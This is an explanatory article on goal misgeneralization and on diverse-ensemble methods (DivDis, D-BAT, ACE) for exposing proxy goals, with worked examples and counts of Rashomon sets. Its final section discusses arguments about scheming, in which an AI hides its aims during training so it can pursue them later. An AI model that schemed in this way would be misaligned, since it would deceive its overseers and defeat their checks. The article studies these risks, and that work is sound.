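# What diverse ensembles miss when the possible proxy goals are very many

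## What is a diverse ensemble meant to find, and what counts as missing something?

Designers train a machine-learning system on examples, which are inputs with correct answers or, for an agent that acts in an environment, situations with rewards. Training adjusts the system until it scores well on these examples. The designers want it to learn a particular rule or objective, called the intended goal. But a finite set of examples also fits other rules, called proxies, which match the intended goal on every example and differ from it elsewhere. The intended goal and its proxies are together called the candidates, and training data is underspecified when it fits more than one candidate.

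*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) discusses a chest X-ray dataset in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but it will then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing it on more X-rays from the same source does not expose the fault, because a rule that detects the drain and a rule that detects the collapsed lung agree on those too.

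Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state in *Goal Misgeneralization* that problems can arise whenever two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on later inputs. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and also on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some rules that fit the data rather than others.

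### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents could still get through the levels, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The intended goal was collecting the coin and the proxy was moving right, and both had earned the same reward on every training level.

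Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so "move right" describes their behavior well but not perfectly.

"Go to the wall" fitted the training levels as well as "move right" did, because the coin had always stood beside a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced different proxies in two parts of the same agent.

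Candidate goals can also form a continuum. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around. That training fits the intended goal, "prefer shields while there are monsters", but it also fits "prefer shields always" and many goals in between. In 200-step episodes, once the monsters were gone, the agent's behavior fell somewhere between those two goals.

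It is also hard to guess which candidate goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. In these agents, shape tended to carry over more strongly than color. Their preferences were consistent, even though nothing in training had fixed them. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs.

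### Training hypotheses to disagree

Ordinary training returns only one candidate, while a diverse ensemble returns several. Each member of the ensemble is a hypothesis, either a separate model or one output head on a shared network, and K is the number of members.

The method has two steps. First, the designers gather an unlabeled pool, a set of inputs without correct answers, usually from the setting where the system will be used. They train all the hypotheses to fit the labeled data, with a penalty for agreeing on the pool. Then people label a few of the disputed inputs, those on which at least two hypotheses give different answers, and keep the hypothesis that does best on them. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with labeled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One hypothesis may sort by animal and another by background, and labeling one photograph of a cow in the desert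 is enough to choose between them.

Repeating ordinary training from several random starts is not a substitute for training models to disagree, since every copy has the same bias toward simple rules. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They altered it so that in training each kind of bird always appeared on its own background. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, two independently trained models followed by the labeling step reached 36.0%, while two hypotheses trained to disagree reached 82.4%. Asking for labels where models disagree is an older idea than training them to disagree, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) connects it with the query-by-committee methods of the 1990s.

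Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used CoinRun to test the remedy too, with a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no rewards. The algorithm then produced two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for, one matching the coin and one matching the right-hand end. A person can choose between them by picking one of two pictures, each typical of one hypothesis. With the coin hypothesis selected and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for an agent with ordinary training and 55.50% for a script that always heads right.

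One bit of human input produced a real gain, but only in one game, and the gain depended on the coin reward being one of the two hypotheses the algorithm produced. The experiment does not show what would have happened with a hundred plausible rewards and only two hypotheses. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the algorithm for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They say one limitation is that hypotheses may learn to disagree based on unrelated features, as long as they still do well on the labeled data.

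### Four cues that always agree

We can state exactly what an ensemble has found in a small invented example. A classifier sorts photographs into "yes" and "no". Each photograph has four binary cues: whether the animal is a cow, the background is grass, the lighting is daylight, and there is a watermark. In the training photographs, the cues always agree. Every "yes" photograph shows a cow on grass in daylight with a watermark, and every "no" photograph shows a camel on sand at night without one.

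Suppose the designers intend the labels to refer to the animal. The training labels would be the same if they had intended the grass, the daylight or the watermark, or a combination such as "a cow and grass" or "at least three of the four cues". Even with four cues, there are a great many such combinations. The unlabeled pool is more informative than the training set because its cues vary independently. All sixteen arrangements, from cow-grass-daylight-watermark to camel-sand-night-no-watermark, are equally common, and fourteen of them mix cues from the two classes.

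### Containing, approximating, flagging

Papers on these methods use "covering" the candidates to mean at least three things. An ensemble *contains* the intended goal if one of its hypotheses gives the same answer as the intended goal on every input in the pool. It *approximates* the intended goal if one of its hypotheses has a low disagreement rate with that goal, meaning that the two differ on a small share of inputs. It *flags* a proxy if its hypotheses disagree on some input where the proxy and the intended goal also differ. The disagreement gives people a reason to label that input, and the label contradicts the proxy.

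The labeling step, as most papers describe it, needs the ensemble to contain the desired hypothesis or at least a good approximation of it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that if the desired hypothesis is not in the set, the second stage "cannot make up for it", since it can only choose among the members. Flagging requires less of the members and resembles what *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* calls a minimal stress test, the easiest intervention on which two candidates disagree.

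Two slightly odd rules help to distinguish the senses in the four-cue example. The outvote rule follows the animal unless the background, lighting and watermark all contradict it, and then it follows them. The contrary rule gives the training answer when all four cues agree, and otherwise gives the opposite of what the background suggests. Both rules fit every training photograph. The table compares five ensembles of one or two hypotheses, with the animal rule as the intended goal.

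| Hypotheses in the ensemble | Contains the animal rule? | Lowest disagreement rate with the animal rule | Share of pool in dispute | Flags the watermark rule? | Flags the outvote rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | yes | 0% | 0% | no | no |
| Outvote | no | 12.5% | 0% | no | no |
| Animal, background | yes | 0% | 50% | yes | yes |
| Background, lighting | no | 50% | 50% | yes | no |
| Background, contrary | no | 37.5% | 87.5% | yes | yes |

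An ensemble containing only the animal rule is exactly right, but nobody can tell, because an ensemble with one member has no disputed inputs. The same is true of an ensemble containing only the outvote rule, which is wrong on one picture in eight. Adding the background rule to the animal rule gives the case the method was designed for, where a label on a picture of a cow in the desert shows which member is right.

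The background and lighting rules together expose the watermark rule, although neither uses the watermark. On a picture of a cow on grass at night without a watermark, the background rule outputs "yes" and the lighting rule outputs "no", so the picture is in dispute. Its correct label, "yes", refutes the watermark rule. The pair does not expose the outvote rule, because that rule differs from the animal rule only on pictures where background, lighting and watermark all agree, and the pair never disagrees on those pictures.

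This pair also shows how the labeling step can mislead. When two hypotheses disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so the first label will always make one of them look correct. Here, that rule would be wrong on half the pool. More labels would expose the mistake, since the chosen rule has an even chance of being wrong on each disputed arrangement. Lee and colleagues report that as few as one label was enough in their experiments. That is believable when the right rule is already among the heads, but it is a poor guide to how many labels people need when they don't know whether it is.

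Pairing background with its contrary rule is a version of an extreme case that Lee and colleagues raise, in which a hypothesis and its exact opposite disagree completely but still rely on the same features of the input. The two rules disagree on every mixed picture, so the pair flags every proxy in the example that the pool could expose, but it also directs people to almost the whole pool. A handful of labels will probably contradict both rules, which warns people that the intended goal lies outside the ensemble but doesn't give them anything to use instead.

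A trained network can approximate a rule more or less closely. The closest real experiment to the four-cue example is a test Lee and colleagues ran on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In training, all four images predict the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues trained four heads and then, for each cue, measured the accuracy of the best head on collages where the cues no longer agreed. The best head scored 99.4% for the digits, 75.1% for the house numbers, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the photographs, where guessing gives 50%. The photographs are hard to classify at that size, but the paper's upper bound for them is 68.7%, so the ensemble still fell well short of the photograph rule. If the designers had meant the photograph rule, four heads would not have been enough, even with only four cues.

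### Many candidates, few hypotheses

The number of candidates, M, may be in the thousands or far higher in real tasks. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments, which raises the question of how K must grow with M. The answer may differ among the three senses, since in the four-cue example two hypotheses could flag everything even if neither was useful. The experimental results also conflict somewhat. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Lee and colleagues found that 20 linear heads spanned the straight-line boundaries consistent with the data, and concluded that enough heads can cover the near-optimal rules. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two hypotheses.

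The choice of inputs matters separately from K. If two candidates give the same answers on every input in the pool, no number of hypotheses will reveal how they differ. We therefore have to ask which inputs belong in the pool, how many (n) it should hold, and which differences between candidates it can reveal.

The remaining proxies depart from the intended goal only under some rare condition, called a trigger. The share of inputs that meet the condition is the trigger rate, ε. With sixteen equally common arrangements, the outvote rule has a trigger rate of 12.5%, which is easy to notice. If the two arrangements that trigger it made up only one picture in ten thousand, its disagreement rate with the animal rule would fall to 0.01%. It would then be an excellent hypothesis by the approximating standard, but it would still get every one of those pictures wrong. Training can miss such proxies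 for the same reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that when the situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal are rare, pursuing the wrong goal is close to optimal by the usual measure of average reward. In CoinRun, misplaced coins in 2% of levels were enough to make a large difference. Whether an ensemble can flag a proxy with a trigger rate of one in ten thousand, or one in a million, depends on whether the pool contains any input that meets the condition and whether anything in training makes the hypotheses disagree on it.

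## How do the methods make hypotheses disagree?

Penalizing agreement on the unlabeled pool is one way to make hypotheses differ. A forum post, *Different way classifiers can be diverse*, describes others for classifiers that sort lions from huskies. According to the post, random starts would probably produce near-copies. Another option is to push the networks' weights apart, but two networks with very different weights can both sort by color. Comparing the networks' answers on a further set of varied animal pictures avoids that problem.

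DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all build such a comparison into the training loss, the number that training drives down. They define agreement differently, and the definition determines which candidates an ensemble can contain.

### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network to turn each input into features and places K small output heads on top. All the heads train together on this loss:

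loss = Σ CE(hᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ MI(hᵢ, hⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

The first and third sums are over the heads, and the second is over all pairs of different heads. The cross-entropy CE(hᵢ) measures head i's error on the labeled data by averaging −log of the probability the head gives to the correct label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms count.

MI is mutual information, which measures how far one head's answer on a pool input predicts the other's. For a yes/no question,

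MI(hᵢ, hⱼ) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) · Pⱼ(b)) ]

where a and b run over "yes" and "no", P(a, b) is the share of the pool on which head i answers a and head j answers b, and Pᵢ(a) is the share on which head i answers a. The result is zero when the answers are statistically independent. If both heads answer "yes" half the time, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when either answer fixes the other. An exact opposite therefore scores as badly as an exact copy, as Lee and colleagues intended.

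The KL term compares pᵢ, the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers that head i gives over the pool, with p, the proportions the designers expect. It is zero when they match. Without this term, a head could answer "yes" to everything in the pool. Its answers would then have zero mutual information with every other head's answers, even though it had found no new rule. Designers usually copy p from the training labels, which assumes that the pool has the same proportions, but Lee and colleagues found that the results did not depend much on the choice of p.

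### D-BAT: contradicting the earlier models

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way and then freezes it. The second model's loss is its error on the labeled data plus α times the average, over the pool, of

A(x) = −log [ p₁(x) · (1 − p₂(x)) + (1 − p₁(x)) · p₂(x) ]

Here p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes" on input x. The expression in brackets is the probability that they would answer differently if each drew its answer at random with those probabilities. A(x) is close to zero when they almost certainly differ and grows without limit as they approach certain agreement. A third model's penalty is the average of its penalties against the first two, and later models follow the same pattern. The weight α ranged from one millionth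 to 1 across the experiments.

The reasoning is a worst-case argument. The pool has no labels, so the first model's error there can't be measured. But if the intended goal is one of the rules that fit the training data, that error can be no larger than the greatest disagreement on the pool between the first model and any rule that fits. The second model is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most.

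Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a small case. Color and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the first model uses color, and the pool contains only inputs on which color and shape conflict. The second model that minimizes the loss then uses shape. Outside such cases, a network may find it easier to disagree by learning to recognize inputs from the pool and changing its answers on those. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling pool inputs from training inputs is easier than learning another feature. They found that the larger networks needed smaller values of α, which they attribute to such shortcuts.

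They advise against training all the models at once, which they found unstable. In their two-dimensional toy task, joint training also missed the simplest solution and found two others, both more complicated. The simplest solution is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong.

With yes/no answers, adding a third model is also difficult. If the first two confidently contradict each other on some input, any answer the third gives will agree with one of them. If the third model gives "yes" the probability p, its penalty on that input is proportional to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the loss pushes it towards favouring neither answer. When a question has more possible answers, the third model can choose a different class from the first two.

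### ACE: disagreement on part of the pool

ACE, the algorithm of Daniels and colleagues, trains its heads together and encourages them to disagree on only some of the pool inputs. The designers choose b, an assumed lower bound on the share of inputs on which the underlying rules differ. Two heads can disagree in two patterns, (yes, no) and (no, yes). For every pool input, the algorithm computes the probability of each pattern by multiplying the two heads' probabilities. It then picks the q inputs most likely to show each pattern, where q is n · b/2 rounded down and n is the number of pool inputs.

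On the chosen inputs, the algorithm treats the pattern as if it were a pair of correct labels:

pool loss = average of [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)] over the (yes, no) inputs
+ average of [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] over the (no, yes) inputs

After each update, the algorithm chooses the inputs again and leaves the rest of the pool out of the loss. The heads start out almost alike, so small accidental differences between them determine which inputs it chooses first. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero to b during training to limit these early choices to the clearest cases.

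Splitting the quota equally between the patterns is wrong for some pools. Daniels and colleagues used a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color and gender always agree in training, but one kind of conflict made up 49% of the pool and the other 1%. For such cases, they rank all combinations of input and pattern in one list and take the top n · b. Designers can also drop a pattern they know is impossible. In a test on detecting faked measurements, a real success always came with good measurements, so Daniels and colleagues used only the pattern in which the measurements look good and the outcome is bad.

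To choose b, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values and keeping the highest one that does not raise the loss on held-out data much. They describe their cut-off for an acceptable increase as ad hoc, and they set it knowing the true disagreement rate.

### Four pictures, worked by hand

The table compares the three losses on a pool of four pictures: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The training set contains only cows on grass, labeled "yes", and camels on sand, labeled "no". The first hypothesis uses the background, so its answers on the pool are yes, no, yes, no. The table gives the pool penalty for five possible second hypotheses. Mutual information is calculated directly from the yes/no answers, in bits. The D-BAT and ACE penalties use natural logarithms and assume that each hypothesis gives its own answer a probability of 0.9. With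 b = 50%, ACE selects one picture for each pattern, while with b = 25% it uses the single ranked list and selects one picture in total.

| Second hypothesis | Its answers | Disagreement rate with background | DivDis (MI) | D-BAT | ACE, b = 50% | ACE, b = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background again | yes, no, yes, no | 0% | 1 | 1.71 | 4.82 | 2.41 |
| Cow or grass | yes, yes, yes, no | 25% | 0.31 | 1.34 | 2.62 | 0.21 |
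| Animal | yes, yes, no, no | 50% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Always "yes" | yes, yes, yes, yes | 50% | 0 | 0.96 | 2.62 | 0.21 |
| Opposite of background | no, yes, no, yes | 100% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

D-BAT gives the animal rule an average penalty of 0.96. On the two pictures where it differs from the background rule, the chance of different answers is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the penalty is −log 0.82, or 0.20. On the two where the rules agree, the chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71.

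DivDis gives the animal rule the lowest penalty. Its KL term separates that rule from "always yes", whose penalty rises by 1 bit if the designers expect equal proportions. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the opposite of the background rule. But that rule gives the wrong answer for cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network can adopt it on the pool only by treating pool pictures differently from training pictures. When α is small, fitting the labels takes priority over the penalty, and the animal rule has the lowest D-BAT penalty of the three rules that fit the labels.

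When b is 50%, ACE gives the animal rule and the opposite rule the same penalty, since both supply one confident example of each pattern. The animal rule is then preferred because it fits the labels better. When b is 25%, one confident disagreement is enough, so the ACE penalty is the same for the last four rows. Daniels and colleagues prove that the true pair of rules minimizes the ACE loss whenever b does not exceed the real rate for either pattern. DivDis has this property only when the two rules are independent, and D-BAT only when they always differ. They also note that other pairs of hypotheses may reach the same minimum, and that even ordinary training trivially has the property. A low ACE loss is therefore weak evidence that the heads have found the right rules.

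Removing the two pictures on which the cues agree reverses the comparison between DivDis and D-BAT. The remaining pictures are a cow on sand and a camel on grass, and the animal rule and the background rule disagree on both. D-BAT's penalty is now lowest for the animal rule, but the mutual information between the two rules, which DivDis minimizes, rises to 1 bit, the worst possible value. Benoit and colleagues prove the same reversal for straight-line classifiers in two dimensions. How far accuracy falls on a badly matched pool has to be measured experimentally.

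This also explains a dispute between the two groups. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure", because two classifiers that use different features can give opposite answers on all the unlabeled data. They showed this on a pool drawn only from the regions where the two features conflict. The pool that Lee and colleagues used in their version of the task also included the regions where the features agree, and the two classifiers are independent on that pool, so each group is right about its own pool. With many candidates, though, one pair of rules may be independent on a pool while another pair differs on 2% of it, so no single target rate can suit every pair. ACE's lower bound is less strict, but a bound low enough for the closest pair barely constrains the others.

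### Diversity without an unlabeled pool

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train without a pool of unlabeled data. They compute each classifier's input gradient at every training example, which shows how its top score would change if the input features changed slightly. They then penalize the dot product of two classifiers' gradients, which is large when both respond to the same features. The classifiers still give the same answers on the training data, but their answers should differ more on inputs further from that data. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty with two classifiers on pictures of paired digits and could not get it to separate the two digits well. They attribute this to the many ways networks can have unrelated gradients and still encode the same information. They concede that more classifiers might have helped, since Teney and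 colleagues used up to 96. The method also gives people no disputed inputs to label unless they collect some unlabeled data afterwards.

### Choosing a member

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to pick a hypothesis once training ends. One is active querying, in which people label the inputs the heads disagree on most, measured for each input x by the sum of |hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments. Another way is to label pool inputs at random. This needs more labels, because many will fall on inputs where the heads agree, but people can do the labeling before training starts.

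The third way needs no new labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that affect a head's answer. On one training picture that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, two heads gave the same answer, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Designers who know that the label refers to the vehicle can choose the head whose map highlights it. This works only if the cues are in different places, so a heat map would be of little use for a cue like lighting, which covers the whole picture.

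Active querying ranks disputed inputs differently as the number of heads, K, grows. With two heads and firm yes/no answers, every disputed input gets the same score. With 64 heads, an even split puts 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs in conflict, while a 63-to-1 split puts only 63 in conflict. People following the scores would label the even splits first. If a single head had found the intended goal and differed from the rest on only a few inputs, those inputs would rank near the bottom of the disputed inputs.

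The number of labels needed to find the best head grows slowly with the number of heads, K. Lee and colleagues derive a bound that depends only on K and the gap in accuracy between the best head and the second best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a bound of this kind. When the gap is Δ, (2/Δ²) · ln(2K/δ) labels on randomly chosen examples are enough to find the best head with probability 1 − δ. For a gap of 20 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 220 labels for two heads, 390 for 64 and 530 for a thousand. The gap matters far more than the number of heads. If the best of a thousand heads leads by only 2 points, the figure rises a hundredfold, to about 53,000, although the designers might then be content with the second best.

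Much of the published evidence does not test how well a designer can choose a hypothesis from the ensemble. Benoit and colleagues assume an oracle that always chooses the best available hypothesis, and Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match heads to rules. The accuracies they report show what the ensemble contained or approximated, and a designer with a few labels may do worse.

### What more members cost

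As the number of hypotheses, K, increases, the work of comparing them grows much faster for ACE than for methods that compare pairs. Pairwise methods have K(K − 1)/2 pairs to consider. ACE considers every pattern of yes/no answers except the two unanimous ones, which makes 2^K − 2 patterns.

| Hypotheses (K) | Pairs | Disagreement patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,022 |
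| 64 | 2,016 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

In DivDis, comparing a pair of heads takes little computation, because the heads share one network and each comparison needs only a two-by-two table of answers they have already produced. Lee and colleagues say a training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because the network has to process a batch from the pool as well as a labeled batch. Benoit and colleagues trained up to 64 heads this way, but accuracy fell as they added more.

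Keeping the loss balanced is harder, because a weight tuned for two heads is unlikely to suit 64. Lee and colleagues sum the disagreement terms over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads, each head has one labeled-data term but belongs to 63 pairs, so the pressure to disagree can outweigh its labeled-data term unless designers reduce λ₁. Benoit and colleagues average over the pairs instead, which makes the pressure on any one pair very weak.

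D-BAT takes more compute because every hypothesis is a complete network with its own training run, and the 64th has to disagree with the 63 earlier ones. Storing the frozen models' answers on the pool would save some computation, but the method would still need 64 training runs in sequence. Benoit and colleagues considered D-BAT "prohibitively expensive" to test at that size.

Batch size limits the number of heads ACE can use before computing power does. For K heads and a batch of n inputs, each pattern gets an equal quota of n · b/(2^K − 2), rounded down. Daniels and colleagues fill the quotas afresh in every batch, with 64 pool inputs per batch in their image experiments. If b is 50%, the patterns share 32 places. Five heads have 30 patterns, so each pattern gets one input. Six heads have 62 patterns, so the quota rounds down to zero and the penalty disappears. A batch of 10,000 inputs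 would raise the limit only from five heads to twelve.

The single ranked list avoids the rounding, but its penalty is too easy to satisfy with many heads. If 63 of 64 heads are identical and the last confidently differs from them on half the pool, those disputed inputs are enough to bring the penalty close to zero, even though the heads hold only two distinct rules. This weakness follows from the formula, but nobody has yet observed it in training, since Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads in all their experiments.

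## How many proxies can fit the same training data?

In the four-cue example, a rule answers "yes" or "no" for each of the sixteen arrangements of cues. Training fixes the answers for the two arrangements in which all four cues agree. A rule can give either answer for the other fourteen and still fit every training photograph, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the training data. One is the intended goal, and the other 16,383 are proxies.

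With d binary cues that always agree in training, there are 2^d arrangements and training fixes the answer on two of them, so the number of candidates is

M = 2^(2^d − 2)

| Cues (d) | Arrangements | Left open by training | Candidates (M) | Candidates with a consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 | 166 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | about 1.07 billion | 7,579 |
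| 6 | 64 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7,828,352 |

If the only cues are animal and background, the four candidates are "cow", "grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass". Each additional cue squares the number of candidates and then multiplies it by four.

Most of the 16,384 candidates are strange rules. Four of them use a single cue, 12 use exactly two, 220 use exactly three, and the other 16,148 use all four. The last column of the table leaves out the strangest by counting only rules with a consistent direction, meaning that changing a camel to a cow, or sand to grass, may turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. Only 166 of the four-cue candidates meet this condition, including the outvote rule but not the contrary rule. This mild assumption about which rules a system could learn cuts the number of four-cue candidates by a factor of about a hundred.

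Most proxies are also far from the intended goal. About 82% of them differ from the animal rule on five to nine of the sixteen arrangements, while only 105 differ on one or two.

A network could use many more than four cues in a real photograph, and with just ten the formula gives a 308-digit number. For real data, it is more informative to restrict the kind of model and count how many of that kind fit the training data.

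### Complete lists for decision trees

For some simple kinds of model, researchers can list every model that does nearly as well as the best one on a training set. They call this list a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It is slightly broader than a set of candidates because its members can make a few more training errors than the best model, and on different examples.

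Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, produced the first complete lists of decision trees that score close to the best. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions about an input, where each answer leads to another question or to a final label. They scored each tree by its share of training errors plus a small penalty for every final label, and kept all the trees within a chosen percentage of the best score. Their algorithm builds trees question by question. It drops a partial tree as soon as even a perfect completion would leave the score outside the limit, so it never examines most of the possible trees.

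A small benchmark called Monk2 had about 10⁸ near-optimal decision trees with a tolerance of 10%. COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether people will be arrested again, had 10¹² with a tolerance of 15% and a lower penalty on tree size. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, by Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), reports that a set can exceed 10¹² trees with only ten yes/no features and at most four questions in a row. They consider more than a million trees impractical to analyze, so their algorithm lists trees from best to worst and can stop at any point.

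These sets are large even though near-optimal models are extremely rare. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that even a large Rashomon set may hold only around 10⁻³⁷ percent of the models in its class. The paper's algorithm takes shortcuts that can miss some trees, but on each of 22 datasets with a known complete list, it recovered at least 98% of the list on average. On one dataset it took 35 seconds, compared with nearly 35 hours for an exact method.

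The number of trees overstates the number of candidates, because different trees can express the same rule. For example, a tree for "a cow and grass" can check for either one first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner et al., 2025) converts each tree into a standard logical formula, which is identical for any two trees that always give the same answers, and then counts the distinct formulas.

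| Dataset | Near-optimal trees (average) | Distinct rules (average) | Trees per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 | 6.0 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 55 | 12.1 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 | 4.9 |
| Breast tumors | 24,052 | 4,657 | 5.2 |

The COMPAS set here is far smaller than the one with 10¹² trees, presumably because its tolerance and size penalty were stricter, and the count depends heavily on both. If the largest sets had a similar ratio of trees to rules, 10¹² trees would still represent roughly 10¹¹ different rules.

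*ArborEnum* (2026) extends exact methods to features with continuous values, such as age, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that the output of a complete search quickly becomes too large to handle. Listing every near-optimal model is generally infeasible for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an "empirical Rashomon set", which contains only the near-optimal models that particular training procedures find.

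Ordinary methods for producing many models may find only a small part of the set that fits the data. Xin and colleagues compared their complete lists of near-optimal decision trees with the trees found by four such methods, such as fitting each tree to a different subset of the data. On the Monk2 dataset, the complete search found 10⁸ near-optimal trees. One of the ordinary methods found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds and the others found about 20,000, and most of these trees were not near-optimal. The ordinary methods also produced many duplicates. If a method drew 20,000 trees from 10⁸ with equal probability, only about two pairs would match, so these methods must strongly favor some trees over others.

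### Many ways to label the same photographs

In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) took a fixed set of photographs and searched for different labelings that a neural network could learn well. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

They trained two networks on the same yes/no labels from different random starts, then calculated an agreement score, which is how often the two gave the same answer on 5,000 new photographs. With random labels, the networks fitted the training photographs perfectly but agreed on about 50% of the new ones, the level expected by chance. When the labels split the ten human-defined classes into two groups of five, the networks agreed on roughly 85% of the new photographs.

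Atanov and colleagues then searched for other labelings with high agreement scores, penalizing similarity between them. They selected 32 that scored comparably to the human ones. On average, two of these labelings matched on about half the photographs, which is as unrelated as two yes/no labelings can be. Most had little in common with the human classes, and some seemed to depend on color, for example by separating blue pictures from orange ones. The number 32 came from a setting in the search, so it is not an upper limit.

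They also designed one labeling by hand, based on how green a single pixel was. A network learned it with 96% accuracy on new photographs, and its accuracy barely changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise. A person comparing the two groups of pictures probably wouldn't notice the rule, so a list of proxies that people think of may leave out some that networks learn easily.

Each network learned from its own set of labels, so the 32 labelings do not yet count as 32 proxies that fit the same training data. In a further experiment, Atanov and colleagues turned them into proxies by training a network only on photographs where a human labeling and a discovered one matched, then testing it where the two conflicted. The network's accuracy on the human labels fell sharply, and its answers tended to follow the discovered labeling. In a version with all ten classes, accuracy was 41%,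 compared with 78% after an ordinary random split. Across many pairs of labelings, the networks tended to learn whichever one had the higher agreement score. When the scores were similar, they followed neither.

### Does a large count make a proxy likely?

Researchers disagree about whether counts like these help to predict what a system will learn. Much of the dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming discusses the argument that more schemers than non-schemers would fit good behavior in training, because many different aims could give a system a reason to scheme, while the motives of a non-schemer must fall within a narrower range. The strict version of this argument assumes that every goal that fits is equally likely. The conclusion of a looser version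 is only that scheming deserves serious weight unless there is reason to think that training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same counting argument implies that large networks nearly always overfit, which means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones from the same source. Among the settings of a large network that fit its training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, but in practice networks rarely overfit that badly. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability.

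The principle fails in the same way in the four-cue example. It assigns a probability of 1 in 16,384 to the animal rule and a combined 98.6% to the rules that use all four cues. If that were right, two training runs would almost never produce the same rule, but training real networks repeatedly tends to produce near-copies of one simple rule.

Some critics of the essay reply that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent years developing methods to prevent it, and that nobody has done the same for scheming. The *Task Discovery* experiments partly address this objection. The same network and training method could memorize random labels perfectly but still generalized when the labels followed a pattern, so the network did not generalize because it was unable to memorize. But its design was itself a product of those years of research.

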